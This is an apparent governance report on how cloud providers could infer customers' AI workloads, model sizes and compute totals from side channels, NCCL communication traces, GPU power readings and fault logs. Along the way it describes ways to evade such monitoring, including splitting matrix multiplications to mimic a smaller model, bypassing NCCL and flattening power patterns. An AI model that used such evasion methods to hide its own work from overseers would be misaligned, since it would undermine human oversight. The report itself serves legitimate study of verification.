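Most research on inferring a model's design comes from computer security and assumes the observer is trying to steal the model. Three papers from 2020 and 2021 illustrate how much the observer's position affects what they can infer.

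In *DeepSniffer* (2020), Hu and colleagues trained a program to infer a neural network's sequence of layers from the duration of each kernel in turn and the volume of data it read and wrote. They tested it on image-recognition networks. The method tolerated noisy readings and didn't require prior knowledge of the network.

In *Leaky DNN*, also from 2020, Wei and colleagues ran a spy program on the same GPU as a victim's training job. The GPU alternated between the two programs, and the spy's performance counters changed with what the victim had just been doing. From these changes, the researchers inferred the types of layers in the victim's model and some of their settings. This attack would rarely be possible on large AI jobs, because their owners usually rent whole GPUs.

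The *Hermes Attack* (Zhu et al., 2021) intercepted traffic on the PCIe link, including model weights, and used it to rebuild models that were as accurate as the originals. A provider has physical access to its servers and could in principle do the same, but it would be copying customer content. NVIDIA's H100 can also encrypt this link in confidential-computing mode.

A review of such attacks on Computer Architecture Today, a blog for computer-architecture researchers, concluded that side channels (indirect signals such as timing) have leaked model designs, but that none can reliably recover the weights of models with billions of parameters. One workaround requires the attacker to have part of the training data, which the review describes as unrealistic in many settings.

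Work from 2025 and 2026 uses the same signals for monitoring. *ShadowScope* (2025) combines performance-counter readings to detect when a GPU program behaves abnormally, for instance because someone has tampered with it. Wave (Xu, Gong and colleagues, ASPLOS 2026) is meant to let someone oversee a model without seeing its contents.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, which describes Wave as related work, reports that Wave identifies families of inference workload with 87% to 93% accuracy, using 24 counters for each kernel. To use Wave, a provider would have to run Nsight Compute, which slows a job far too much for routine use.

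The instructions for Wave's published code, from sept-usc, describe a different task, checking claims about a model's size:

- To check a minimum size, the researchers give Wave one claim that is 25% below the true size, which it should accept, and one that is 25% above, which it should reject. They ran versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on an H100 and two consumer GPUs.
- To check a maximum size, they simulate a cheat who splits the model's large matrix multiplications into smaller ones so that it looks like a smaller model. The data covers one unsplit case, three in which every multiplication is split and ten in which between one and five are, all in layers only 1,024 wide.

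This would suit a regulator better than guessing a workload's family, because many rules depend on size. A customer could also use it to check that a cloud service runs the large model it charges for. In both cases, one party must first make a specific claim, and someone the other party trusts must run the profiler.

### Google's record of communication among GPUs

Communication traces are much closer to being routinely collected. GPUs working on the same job usually exchange data through NCCL. As *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) explains, this NVIDIA library is open source and works over NVLink, PCIe and InfiniBand, a type of fast network between servers. Version 2.23 added an interface that lets other software record the library's operations.

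Google's straggler detection relies on the Collective Communication Analyzer (CoMMA), a plugin library that uses that interface. CoMMA is on by default in Google's standard software images for several machine types, including the A4 and A3 Ultra. Google Cloud's list of these images includes node images for its managed Kubernetes service and ready-made deep learning containers. Customers who build their own images have to add CoMMA themselves.

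Google Cloud's *Enable, disable, and configure CoMMA* sets out what the library does with the data:

| Question | Google's documentation |
|---|---|
| What does it record by default? | Every kind of NCCL operation, both collective and between pairs of GPUs, with metadata and completion times |
| What else can the customer switch on? | The timing of each network transfer within an operation |
| Where does the data go by default? | To Google's services |
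| Can the customer keep it? | Yes, by choosing to export it only to a local file, or both to a file and to Google |
| How does the customer turn it off? | By setting `NCCL_TELEMETRY_MODE` to 0 before the job starts |

A customer who turns CoMMA off, or keeps the data local, generally loses Google's detection of slow and stuck nodes, so many will leave it on. Google suggests that customers export the raw records and check them against their own security policies.

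Google's guides don't list every metadata field CoMMA collects. They mention the algorithm NCCL used and histograms of how long operations took, but not the size of each message, which would reveal the most. NVIDIA's recording tool, Inspector, uses the same NCCL interface. *Where Did My NCCL Calls Go?* (Laso, Salimi Beni et al., 2026) reports that Inspector stores the message size, the number format and the group of GPUs involved. CoMMA could plausibly record these too, and a customer could check by looking at the exported file.

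CoreWeave collects fine-grained records of NCCL operations and applies its own detection algorithms to them. CoreWeave's *Enable GPU Straggler Detection* lists message sizes, latency and bandwidth among the readings, and the system can trace a slow operation to an individual GPU. CoreWeave turns straggler detection on by default in recent versions of SUNK, its service for running Slurm on Kubernetes, but customers can disable it in their cluster's settings. Only jobs outside containers need extra setup, a line in their launch script.

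### Gaps in the record

CoMMA can miss most collective operations. In benchmarks that Laso and colleagues ran on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer with four A100s per node, CoMMA recorded 6% to 25% of these operations because it received information from only one process per node. Inspector recorded 62% to 70%.

In another test, which trained an image-recognition network on 16 GPUs, CoMMA recorded a quarter of the AllReduce operations, in which GPUs add up their numbers and each receives the total. It recorded 8% of the broadcasts, in which one GPU sends the same data to all the others. It also reported 24.8 seconds of communication in a job that lasted 19.9 seconds. Such figures are unreliable for calculating what share of its time a customer's job spent communicating.

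The missing records matter less for working out the pattern, because every GPU in a group takes part in the same AllReduce and a complete record from one can stand in for the rest. In the benchmarks, CoMMA captured every AllReduce for the processes it monitored. Traffic within a server is a bigger gap, because CoMMA relies on helper operations that NCCL normally uses only between servers. These tests used one version of the public code on a machine outside Google Cloud, so coverage on Google's own machines could be better.

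### How communication reveals the layout of a job

Suppose the 512 GPUs from the earlier example are training a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. The developer places 40 layers on one server and 40 on another, so each copy of the model takes 16 GPUs and there are 32 copies. With sequences of 8,192 tokens and 16-bit numbers, a complete communication trace would show three patterns on a typical GPU:

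| How the work is split | Operation | Amount of data | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, among the 8 GPUs in a server | AllReduce | 134 MB each time | About 160 times per sequence |
| Pipeline parallelism, between the 2 servers | Send and receive | 134 MB each way | Once each way per sequence |
| Data parallelism, among the 32 copies | AllReduce | 8.75 GB in total | Once per training step |

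An analyst could reconstruct the layout from these traces. The groups have 8, 2 and 32 members, which multiply to 512. Tensor parallelism normally needs four AllReduce operations per layer in training, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so 160 of them imply 40 layers on each server. At two bytes each, the 8.75 GB of gradients cover about 4.4 billion parameters, and 16 such portions make 70 billion. Counting the gradient sums also gives the number of training steps, which memory readings don't show.

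The analyst has to make assumptions at every stage, though:

- If the GPUs sum gradients in 32-bit numbers, 8.75 GB would mean a model of 35 billion parameters. A record of the number format would resolve this.
- If the software recalculates results to save memory, it may repeat two of the four AllReduce operations in each layer. The count would rise to 240, and the analyst would wrongly infer 120 layers.
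- A message of 134 MB gives only the product of tokens and width. It would also fit 16,384 tokens in a layer 4,096 wide.
- Some training software splits the AllReduce of gradients into two different operations and uses one of them to gather weights as well, so an analyst can't simply add up all the bytes.

If CoMMA misses traffic within servers, Google wouldn't see the 160 AllReduce operations that reveal the number of layers, but it could still see the gradient sums and the transfers between the two servers.

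Mixture-of-experts models leave another sign, an all-to-all exchange in which each GPU sends different data to each of the others, because each token has to reach the GPUs that hold its experts. Wu and colleagues describe both this exchange and the AllReduce of tensor parallelism in inference. A developer can avoid leaving a record of either operation by writing communication code that bypasses NCCL.

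### Training and inference

Communication traces are probably more useful for distinguishing training from inference than for measuring a model. Inference has no gradients to sum, and a chatbot's copies mostly work independently, so a large exchange among many copies of a model every few seconds strongly suggests training.

Changes in message size over time can also help distinguish the two workloads, since a size that rises and falls throughout the day suggests inference, while one that stays the same for weeks suggests training. Wu and colleagues note that language-model training is highly repetitive because the batch size and sequence length are fixed, whereas inference varies with what users send. In the 70-billion-parameter model, tensor parallelism would exchange about 1 MB at a time while generating text for 64 users, and about 0.16 MB for 10 users.

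Several kinds of work remain hard to tell apart. Full fine-tuning produces the same operations as training from scratch, and an analyst might distinguish them only by how long the job lasts. When the developer freezes most of the weights, the gradient sum covers only the remaining weights, which could make a large model look small. Processing a large set of documents in equal batches could produce message sizes as steady as training does, though without the gradient sums. Some scientific programs also use NCCL and repeat the same exchanges for days.

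Jobs on a single GPU leave no such trace, and a job within one server may leave very little. For large jobs, turning off CoMMA removes the operation names but doesn't hide the traffic between servers. Google would still have per-minute byte counts. Ahmed and Kumar's detector starts by mapping which nodes communicate. Such a map could reveal groups of servers exchanging data, though the provider would have to guess which operation produced each transfer.

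## Power and energy readings

Providers meter the electricity a customer's instances use, even if the customer switches off every monitoring agent. Power readings can show whether a rented cluster is working or idle, which billing records do not. If the readings are frequent enough, an analyst can often distinguish training from inference too, but most of the readings that providers routinely collect are too infrequent for that.

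### The meters between the grid and the GPU

Providers meter power partly to avoid overloading their circuits. *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse et al., 2023) describes a system for Microsoft Azure that reads the total power of a row of 40 servers and slows the GPUs if the row gets too close to its limit. The system works entirely out-of-band, and in 2023 an out-of-band command to lower a GPU's clock speed or power could take 40 seconds to take effect. In simulations, the system let an inference cluster run 30% more servers on the same power supply.

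Utilities need much less detail. They compare a site's planned and actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA.

| Meter | What it covers | Timing | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the GPU board | One GPU | A new value about every 100 milliseconds | The customer through the driver, or the provider through the management controller |
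| Server power supplies | The whole server, including processors and fans | Varies by server | The provider, through the management controller |
| Rack or row meter | All the servers on one supply | A delay of about 2 seconds in Azure's system | The provider's power-management software |
| Building meter | Everything on the site, including cooling | Intervals of 5 to 15 minutes for the utility | The utility and the provider's facilities staff |

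Patel and colleagues found that GPUs accounted for about 60% of a server's power on average.

### How accurate NVIDIA's reading is

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 GPUs and checked about 20 of them against an external meter. They found that the error in a GPU's own power reading was usually proportional to the power drawn, up to about 5% either way. On a 700-watt GPU that is 35 watts, whereas NVIDIA says the reading is accurate to within 5 watts. The error comes mainly from small differences among the resistors that measure the current, so the percentage stays nearly constant for any one GPU. A provider can therefore trust a rise or fall on one GPU more than a difference between two. Across thousands of GPUs the errors may largely cancel, though Yang and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed.

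The timing of readings causes larger errors. On the A100 and H100, the "instant" reading covers only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, and power draw could be very different during the other 75. Yang and colleagues ran a load on an A100 that rose and fell every 100 milliseconds, and the errors in their energy measurements had a standard deviation of up to 30%. They brought this below 5% by adding short pauses so that the sensor caught different parts of the cycle.

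The H100's default power reading is an average over one second, which hides short changes. If a GPU alternates between 700 and 200 watts every half second, the reading stays at 450 watts. According to Choukse and colleagues, GPUs can also exceed their rated power for around 50 milliseconds while averaging within it over a full second. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA GPUs supply only about ten new values a second, so querying the sensor more often than that doesn't help.

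The sensors of GPUs inside a working server are harder to check. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) compares NVIDIA's reading during training with that of a calibrated meter on the power supplies of a server with four H100s. The meter also measures the power drawn by the processors and memory, so only part of the gap between the two readings is sensor error.

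### The pattern of synchronized training

During the forward and backward passes of training, each GPU draws close to its rated power. When the GPUs pause to sum their gradients, the tensor cores are mostly idle and the power drops. Choukse and colleagues published readings from a large job on H100 racks that show these swings, and they report that power between steps can fall close to the idle level.

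The dips coincide because every GPU waits for the same exchange. If each of the 512 GPUs in the one-day job dropped from 650 to 150 watts, the load on the provider's supply would fall by 256 kilowatts almost at once. The same drop across 38,000 GPUs, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, would be 19 megawatts. Uptime Intelligence's *Erratic power profiles of AI clusters* (2024) mentions several independent reports of large power swings from training clusters.

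The size of the power drop depends on the model and the software. Patel and colleagues trained three language models on a server with eight A100s. Between steps, power fell to 75% of the rated level for RoBERTa, 50% for GPT-NeoX and 20%, the idle level, for Flan-T5. Developers can make the dips shallower by overlapping communication with computation, so a well-tuned job may be harder to recognise.

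Most of the swings in the H100 readings repeated between 0.2 and 3 times a second. Ten readings a second are enough to follow them, but Google's one reading a minute is too few.

Checkpoints may be easier to spot at that rate, because power also falls while the GPUs wait for the save to finish. If each save takes two minutes and happens every few hours, even one reading a minute would show power dropping on all 512 GPUs together at regular intervals. But some training software saves checkpoints in the background, which avoids this drop.

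### Inference follows demand

Patel and colleagues recorded two phases in a GPU's power draw when it answered a request. Power spiked while the GPU processed the prompt, often above the rated level and usually for less than a second, then settled at a lower, steadier level while the GPU generated the answer. Longer prompts raised the spike, whereas longer answers only extended the steady phase. Prompts reach different servers at different times, so the spikes don't coincide and the total power for a row of servers is much steadier than the reading for one GPU.

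They also compared training and inference clusters in production at a large cloud provider:

| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Highest draw, as a share of the power supply's capacity | 97% | 79% |
| Largest jump within 2 seconds, as a share of capacity | 37.5% | 9% |
| Pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | A daily cycle with small short-term changes |

The inference cluster served people who were waiting for replies, which explains the daily cycle. Bulk document processing might not show one.

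These measurements date from 2023, but the contrast seems to hold on newer hardware. *Lit Silicon* (2025) describes training as using nearly all its available power, with large swings, and inference as leaving much more of it unused. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), which covers NVIDIA's B200 generation, reports that power stays flat while GPUs generate tokens, because memory bandwidth limits them. The service in that paper processes prompts and generates answers on separate GPUs, so a provider hosting one like it might see the prompt-processing GPUs near full power and the others steady at a lower level.

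### From a month of energy to a range of FLOP

Every operation uses energy, so a cluster's total consumption limits how much it can have computed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, express the relationship like this:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

To estimate a month's computation, an analyst subtracts overhead, such as idle power and cooling, from the total energy and divides the result by the energy per operation. The energy per operation is hard to determine because it varies with the number format, the values in the calculation, the distance the data travels and the chip's voltage. Kimpson and colleagues cite estimates for an older generation of chips that range from 0.03 to 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a single arithmetic operation or memory access.

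Take the earlier bill for 1,250 servers with eight H100s each, held for 30 days, and suppose the rack meters recorded 6.3 gigawatt-hours. That is an average of 7 kilowatts per server. It is a plausible figure, since *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which H100 servers peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below their official rating. The calculation has four steps:

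1. If the GPUs use 60% of the power, each draws 525 watts on average.
2. If an idle H100 draws 20% of its 700-watt rating, like the A100s in Patel and colleagues' tests, 385 watts remain for computation.
3. Over 10,000 GPUs and 30 days, 385 watts each comes to 1.0 × 10^13 joules.
4. At 1.2 picojoules per operation, that energy pays for 8.3 × 10^24 operations.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

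| GPUs' share of server power | Energy per operation | Utilization this implies | Operations in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 picojoules | 17% | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 1.8 picojoules | 22% | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 1.2 picojoules | 32% | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 0.8 picojoules | 49% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 70% | 0.8 picojoules | 60% | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The highest estimate is 3.6 times the lowest, and the European threshold of 10^25 falls between them. The values for energy per operation are illustrative. At a 60% GPU share, they give about the same range of utilization as the earlier estimates from billing records, so an analyst with an energy reading still has to guess how efficiently the customer used the chips.

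Using 8-bit arithmetic would widen the range further. It runs about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so if the power draw is similar, each operation takes about half the energy and the estimate doubles.

A provider that reads each GPU's power separately doesn't have to guess the GPUs' share of the server's power. Sensor error matters much less than that guess, since a 5% error in the GPU readings would change the total by only about 7%. The provider could narrow the range further by rerunning the customer's declared work on similar hardware and measuring the energy per operation.

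The energy reading also lowers the upper limit on operations calculated from the bill. If an H100 needs its full 700 watts to reach its peak speed, a GPU averaging 525 watts can have averaged at most about 69% of that speed. That lowers the limit for the month from 2.6 × 10^25 operations to 1.8 × 10^25. The new limit isn't strict, because a chip running at a lower voltage can perform more operations per joule.

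The provider could also rule out that the cluster sat idle because the software wasn't ready, since 10,000 idle GPUs would use only about 1 gigawatt-hour. But like the bill, the energy total doesn't show whether the cluster did one large training run or twenty small ones.

### Two laboratory studies of supply current

Operators do not routinely sample power nearly as fast as two laboratory studies from 2026 did. Both studies measured the current to an NVIDIA H200's auxiliary power supply with a Rogowski coil, a loop that clips around a cable and senses changes in current. The coil doesn't depend on the customer's software, but attaching it requires physical access to the server.

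Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, sampled the current ten million times a second (10 MHz). They recorded 930 traces of five seconds each:

- 510 of training, using 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in three ways, one of which updated only a small set of added weights.
- 170 of inference with the same models.
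- 250 of 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying memory and leaving the GPU idle.

One classifier used features of each trace that don't depend on how much current the GPU drew, mostly the share of the signal at different frequencies. It sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

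The optimizer step was the clearest sign of training. Memory bandwidth limits the GPU during this step, which causes a brief drop in current that inference doesn't produce. Nearly all of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and accuracy stayed between 92% and 97% as Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate in stages to 38 kHz, the lowest rate they tested. That is still thousands of times faster than NVIDIA's sensor updates, and over two million times faster than Google's published readings.

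The test conditions were also more controlled than in a real cloud. Each program ran in a loop for the whole recording, and every training trace contained at least one complete optimizer step. The inference runs only processed prompts, while a real service would also generate text. Leaving out generation made the test harder in one respect, because prompt processing resembles the forward pass of training. The tests used a single GPU, so communication between GPUs did not affect the pattern.

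*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested a monitor that checks whether a GPU's supply current resembles that of the work the customer declared. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200 kHz and fitted the monitor only to permitted work (generating tokens, processing prompts and idling). The monitor scores how unusual each five-second window is and raises an alarm if the scores of three out of five consecutive windows exceed a threshold.

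The detector flagged every window of ordinary training that Kimpson used to check it. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of token-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows. It raised no alarms in 28 minutes of token generation and one in more than eight hours of idling. The token-generation test was too short to establish a low false-alarm rate, and Kimpson calculates that the true rate during token generation could be as high as six an hour.

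The monitor depends heavily on complete recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the recordings, the monitor flagged every window of prompt processing. A monitor fitted to about four minutes of token generation from a single day flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Mistakes can also cause the monitor to miss work it should flag. In one test, Kimpson fitted the monitor to token generation alone but used idle recordings as well to set the threshold. This raised the threshold so high that the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training.

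An alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared, which could be a physics simulation. Kimpson tested one small model (168 million parameters) on one GPU. Kimpson also trained a classifier on new recordings that followed Gargiulo and Kulp's design, and it mistook all the prompt processing for training. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, trained on their own ordinary traces, made that mistake only 2.4% of the time. The 97% accuracy may therefore not carry over to other servers and workloads.

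### How power smoothing weakens the pattern

The power swings that help an analyst recognise a training job can also damage the electricity grid. Long transmission lines and power-station turbines have natural frequencies, and a load that rises and falls at one of these frequencies can set off growing oscillations. Choukse and colleagues describe an incident in January 2019, when an unstable power plant in Florida caused oscillations that stopped only after operators disconnected it. They warn that a large training job could produce a bigger disturbance than the one at the plant, which was about 200 megawatts.

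They compare three ways to fill the dips, which affect the readings differently:

| Method | How it works | Reading at the GPU | Reading at the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler software | Runs extra matrix multiplications when the GPU's activity drops | Flatter | Flatter |
| Smoothing in the GPU, introduced with NVIDIA's GB200 | Keeps power above a set floor and limits how fast it changes | Flatter | Flatter |
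| Energy storage in the rack | Charges during the dips and discharges during the peaks | Unchanged | Flatter |

The power floor on a GB200 can be as high as 90% of the rated power. A GPU rated at 1,000 watts would then draw at least 900 watts between training steps, even if the work needed only 200. Some of the power pattern would remain, because short peaks can still reach 110% of the rating. The GPU can also stay at the floor for a set time after the work stops, which makes it harder to tell when a job ended.

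Smoothing also distorts estimates of compute. In a simulation based on the H100 readings, Choukse and colleagues found that a 90% floor increased energy use by 10.5%. An analyst who didn't know about the floor would count the extra energy as computation. Filler software would inflate estimates from hardware counters as well, because the tensor cores actually perform its matrix multiplications.

The provider may know that power smoothing is on, since it can set the GB200's power floor from outside the customer's operating system. A customer who asks for a high floor is probably running a large synchronized job, because serving a chatbot does not cause comparable power swings.

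Grid protection could also lead providers to take much faster readings. Choukse and colleagues recommend monitoring power throughout the data centre and analysing its frequencies in real time, in case smoothing fails. A provider would need more than 40 readings a second to detect power swings that repeat up to 20 times a second. That is more than 2,400 times as many readings as Google publishes, but about a thousandth of the slowest rate in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests.

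## Fault and interruption logs

When the power draw of 10,000 rented GPUs drops at the same moment, the provider can check its fault logs for the cause. If a single server failed a few seconds earlier, the GPUs were probably all running one job. The provider could not tell this from the bill or the month's energy total.

### What the logs contain

Providers keep these records mainly to repair machines and to explain downtime to customers.

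| Record | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Xid error | "GPU has fallen off the bus" | The NVIDIA driver |
| Memory error count | Errors that the GPU couldn't correct, and faulty memory rows that it replaced with spare ones | The GPU, through the driver |
| Link error | A high rate of wrong bits on an NVLink connection, or a network port that keeps going down | The GPUs and network switches |
| Overheating | A GPU that slows down to protect itself | Sensors, through the driver or the management controller |
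| Failed health check | A server that has stopped responding or lost access to its storage | Monitoring software |
| Node replacement | A spare server that takes over from a broken one | The provider's allocation records or the customer's job scheduler |
| Interruption report | The time and cause of a virtual machine's stop | The provider |

An Xid error is a numbered fault message that the NVIDIA driver writes to the system log. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs* explains that on a Linux virtual machine, this is the customer's own log. A provider that hands over whole GPUs therefore needs an agent or the customer's help to read it. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* describes servers that may also record a fatal bus error in a separate hardware log when the driver reports that a GPU has disappeared.

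Google evidently learns of some Xid errors too, because abhijithmp and Ketkar list critical Xid errors and overheating among the faults that Google repairs urgently. For less urgent repairs, Google gives customers seven days' notice and names the failing component. Customers can also report a server they suspect of silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without raising an error.

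The sample interruption report in the same guide lists the customer's project, the virtual machine and its zone. It records the time of the interruption to the microsecond and gives the cause as a planned network update. Google completed that diagnosis 38 minutes after the machine stopped.

### Which Xid codes point to hardware

Some Xid codes usually mean broken hardware, and others usually mean a mistake in the customer's program:

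| Code | Meaning | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | General software error | The customer's program |
| 31 | The program tried to use an invalid memory address | The customer's program |
| 43 | The GPU stopped processing the program's work | The customer's program |
| 48 | Memory error that the GPU can't correct | Hardware |
| 74 | NVLink error | Hardware |
| 79 | The driver can't reach the GPU ("fallen off the bus") | Hardware, often a poor connection |
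| 94 | Memory error that the GPU contained by ending the affected program | Hardware |
| 119 or 120 | The processor that handles control tasks on the GPU (the GSP) stopped responding | Hardware or its built-in software |

Providers sort Xid codes in much the same way. Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle Recoverable Xid Errors?* classes 31 and 43 as non-hardware faults and tells customers to rerun the job, then check their code. Huawei Cloud's *What Can I Do If an Xid Error Is Displayed* says the hardware needs to go offline for repair after codes 74 and 79.

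An error code alone doesn't always identify the cause. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports 62 illegal memory accesses in ByteDance's largest jobs over a month, 41 caused by customer-side code and 21 by the infrastructure. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan et al., 2025) examines errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. When an A100's power-management unit had a communication fault, an error in the GPU's memory-management unit followed 88% of the time. An engineer who saw only the memory-management error might blame the program.

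NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* tells operators to keep the whole message, the surrounding log entries, the GPU model and the driver version. It also gives rules for interpreting combinations of codes, but these don't help when the driver writes no code. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) found that 57% of PCIe failures on one of Meta's clusters came without the matching Xid error.

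### One broken GPU, from fault to restart

Suppose the customer with 1,250 servers and 10,000 H100s is using them all for one training run. The job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, most recently at 13:40. The times below are invented, but they fit the delays that Wan and colleagues report: about a minute to detect a clear error, 2 to 15 minutes to find the faulty machine, and often more than 10 minutes to restart a job of this size.

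| Time | What happens | What the provider's logs could show |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | One GPU loses its connection to the rest of its server | A PCIe error on that server, and Xid 79 if an agent reads the customer's log |
| Seconds later | The other 9,999 GPUs reach the next gradient sum and wait | A fall in power and network traffic on all 1,250 servers |
| 14:01 | Monitoring software finds the error and stops the job | GPU memory emptying, if an agent reports it |
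| 14:06 | The customer's software removes the broken server and brings in a spare | A repair status for one server, and a start or a rise in power on another |
| 14:08 | The servers restart the program and load the 13:40 checkpoint | A burst of reads from storage |
| 14:20 | Training resumes | The earlier pattern of power and traffic |
| 14:40 | The job gets back to the point it had reached at 14:00 | Nothing, because repeated steps look like new ones |

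Ordinary GPU utilization readings may not show a halt in a multi-GPU job, because a GPU waiting for the others is still running a communication kernel. The reading may stay at 100% until someone stops the job. Power draw and network traffic are better evidence of a halt.

The wait can last much longer if the GPU fails without an error message. NCCL, the library that carries out the exchange, times out only after 30 or 60 minutes at the settings Wan and colleagues describe. ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, starts its checks sooner, for instance when network traffic has been zero for 10 minutes. A cloud provider could run the same test from its switches, without any software on the customer's servers.

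Repair times vary just as widely. On Delta, a GSP fault on one A100 ended the user's job at once, but the server stayed out of service for 23 hours while it drained and rebooted. An H100 was down for only two minutes after containing a memory error. In both cases, the GPU's utilization fell as the job ended.

### How often large jobs stop

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is the usual benchmark. It covers 54 days in which Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 16,384 H100s. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for example to upgrade firmware, and the other 419 were unexpected. The rate follows from simple arithmetic:

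54 days × 24 hours ÷ 419 = one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours

16,384 GPUs × 3.1 hours = one for every 51,000 GPU-hours

Wan and colleagues quote 2.78 hours for the same run and describe it as the time between hardware failures. That figure matches the average time between all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.

GPU problems caused 268 of the 419 unexpected stops, or 64%, according to the counts in Meta's table. Meta reports 58.7% because the table understates the percentage for faulty GPUs. Software bugs caused 54 stops, and network switches or cables caused 35. Automation handled nearly all the stops, and only three required significant intervention by engineers. The job spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

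Kokolis and colleagues studied two of Meta's research clusters, with 16,000 and 8,000 A100s, over 11 months. For jobs on more than 128 GPUs, they found 6.50 infrastructure failures per 1,000 server-days on the larger cluster and 2.34 on the smaller. They suspect that the larger cluster's workloads put more stress on its GPUs.

They also report that a job on 1,024 GPUs failed every 7.9 hours on average, a figure that *TrainMover* (2024) repeats. This average doesn't fit their other results. At 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days, a job of that size would run for about 29 hours between failures, and one on 4,096 GPUs for about 7 hours. The failure rate is a better starting point for analysis.

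Many of the interruptions in ByteDance's records have nothing to do with broken GPUs. Wan and colleagues list about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 language-model jobs in three months. Errors from CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, made up 36%, and jobs that hung without a message made up 10%. In another 17%, engineers restarted jobs to change the code or data. Only about 0.5% appear as GPU memory errors or missing GPUs, although faulty hardware can also cause CUDA errors and hangs.

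For smaller projects, *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 GPUs, and *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) collects figures for two earlier models, OPT and BLOOM.

| Job or cluster | Event | GPU-hours per event |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 992 A100s | Any interruption | About 8,000 |
| BLOOM, 384 GPUs | GPU failure | 32,000 to 65,000 |
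| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | Unexpected interruption | 51,000 |
| Meta's larger research cluster | Infrastructure failure in a large job | 30,000 |
| Meta's smaller research cluster | Infrastructure failure in a large job | 82,000 |
| K2, 480 GPUs | Hardware fault | About 80,000 |
| A ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs | Any restart | About 9,000 |
| Delta's H100s | Critical fault message | About 1,200 |

Much of the spread comes from what each team counted. The Delta figure is low because it covers fault messages, some of which a job can survive. On Delta's A100s, an NVLink error had a 54% chance of ending the job. An analyst who mistook the Delta figure for an interruption rate would expect Llama 3 training to have stopped more than 40 times as often as it did.

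### Telling one job from many

The earlier bill for 1,250 servers had at least four explanations. At Llama 3's rate, a busy cluster of that size would suffer about 140 unexpected interruptions in 30 days, or one every five hours. The effect of each would depend on what the customer was running:

| What the customer is running | Effect of one broken server |
|---|---|
| One training run | All 10,000 GPUs stop and later resume together |
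| Twenty equal training runs | 500 GPUs stop, and 9,500 continue |
| A chatbot | The GPUs that share that copy of the model stop, and other copies take over its users |
| Nothing | No change on the other servers |

One such halt might be a coincidence, but if repeated faults in different servers each stop the same 10,000 GPUs, those GPUs are almost certainly working on one job. The provider could then estimate the month's largest run at about 8.7 × 10^24 operations, close to the European threshold of 10^25, instead of 4.4 × 10^23.

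Google could probably make this comparison for its reserved machines with the power readings, traffic counts and interruption reports it already collects out-of-band. One reading a minute is enough because the halt lasts many minutes. Even a building's power meter might show the halt on the largest jobs. Meta reports that starting or shutting down a whole training job can change a data centre's power draw by tens of megawatts.

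The provider has to check that the trouble began in a single server, because a system-wide outage would stop twenty unrelated training runs at once. Delta had eight such outages during one period of the study, caused by network and storage problems, maintenance and, once, a tornado. None resulted from a GPU error.

A fault in one server can also lead the scheduler to stop unrelated jobs. Kokolis and colleagues describe a job on 1,024 GPUs that failed and was requeued 35 times. Because the job had high priority, the scheduler repeatedly stopped other work to make room for it, causing 548 further interruptions that affected more than 7,000 GPUs. An observer with coarse readings might mistake all that activity for one job. Readings over several hours should correct the mistake, since the displaced jobs would not all resume together.

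Simultaneous stops also do not prove that a job is training. A large physics simulation can depend on every server in the same way, so the provider would need other evidence to identify the kind of work.

### What a restart shows about checkpoints

A restarted job normally goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats the work it lost. The provider can't see how far back the job went, but the timing of the next save may indicate how often it saves. If the software saves every 500 steps and restarts from one of those saves, its next checkpoint should come 500 steps after training resumes. The time between resumption and the next burst of writes to storage would then give the interval.

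The restart also helps distinguish checkpoints from other regular writes, because it shifts the checkpoint schedule. If a job saves every 30 minutes of training and resumes at 14:20, its next checkpoint will come at about 14:50, whereas a backup that runs on the hour will still run at 15:00.

Without storage records, the provider can estimate the interval that would waste the least time. Kokolis and colleagues give a standard approximation, which amounts to:

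best interval = √(2 × time to save a checkpoint × average time between failures)

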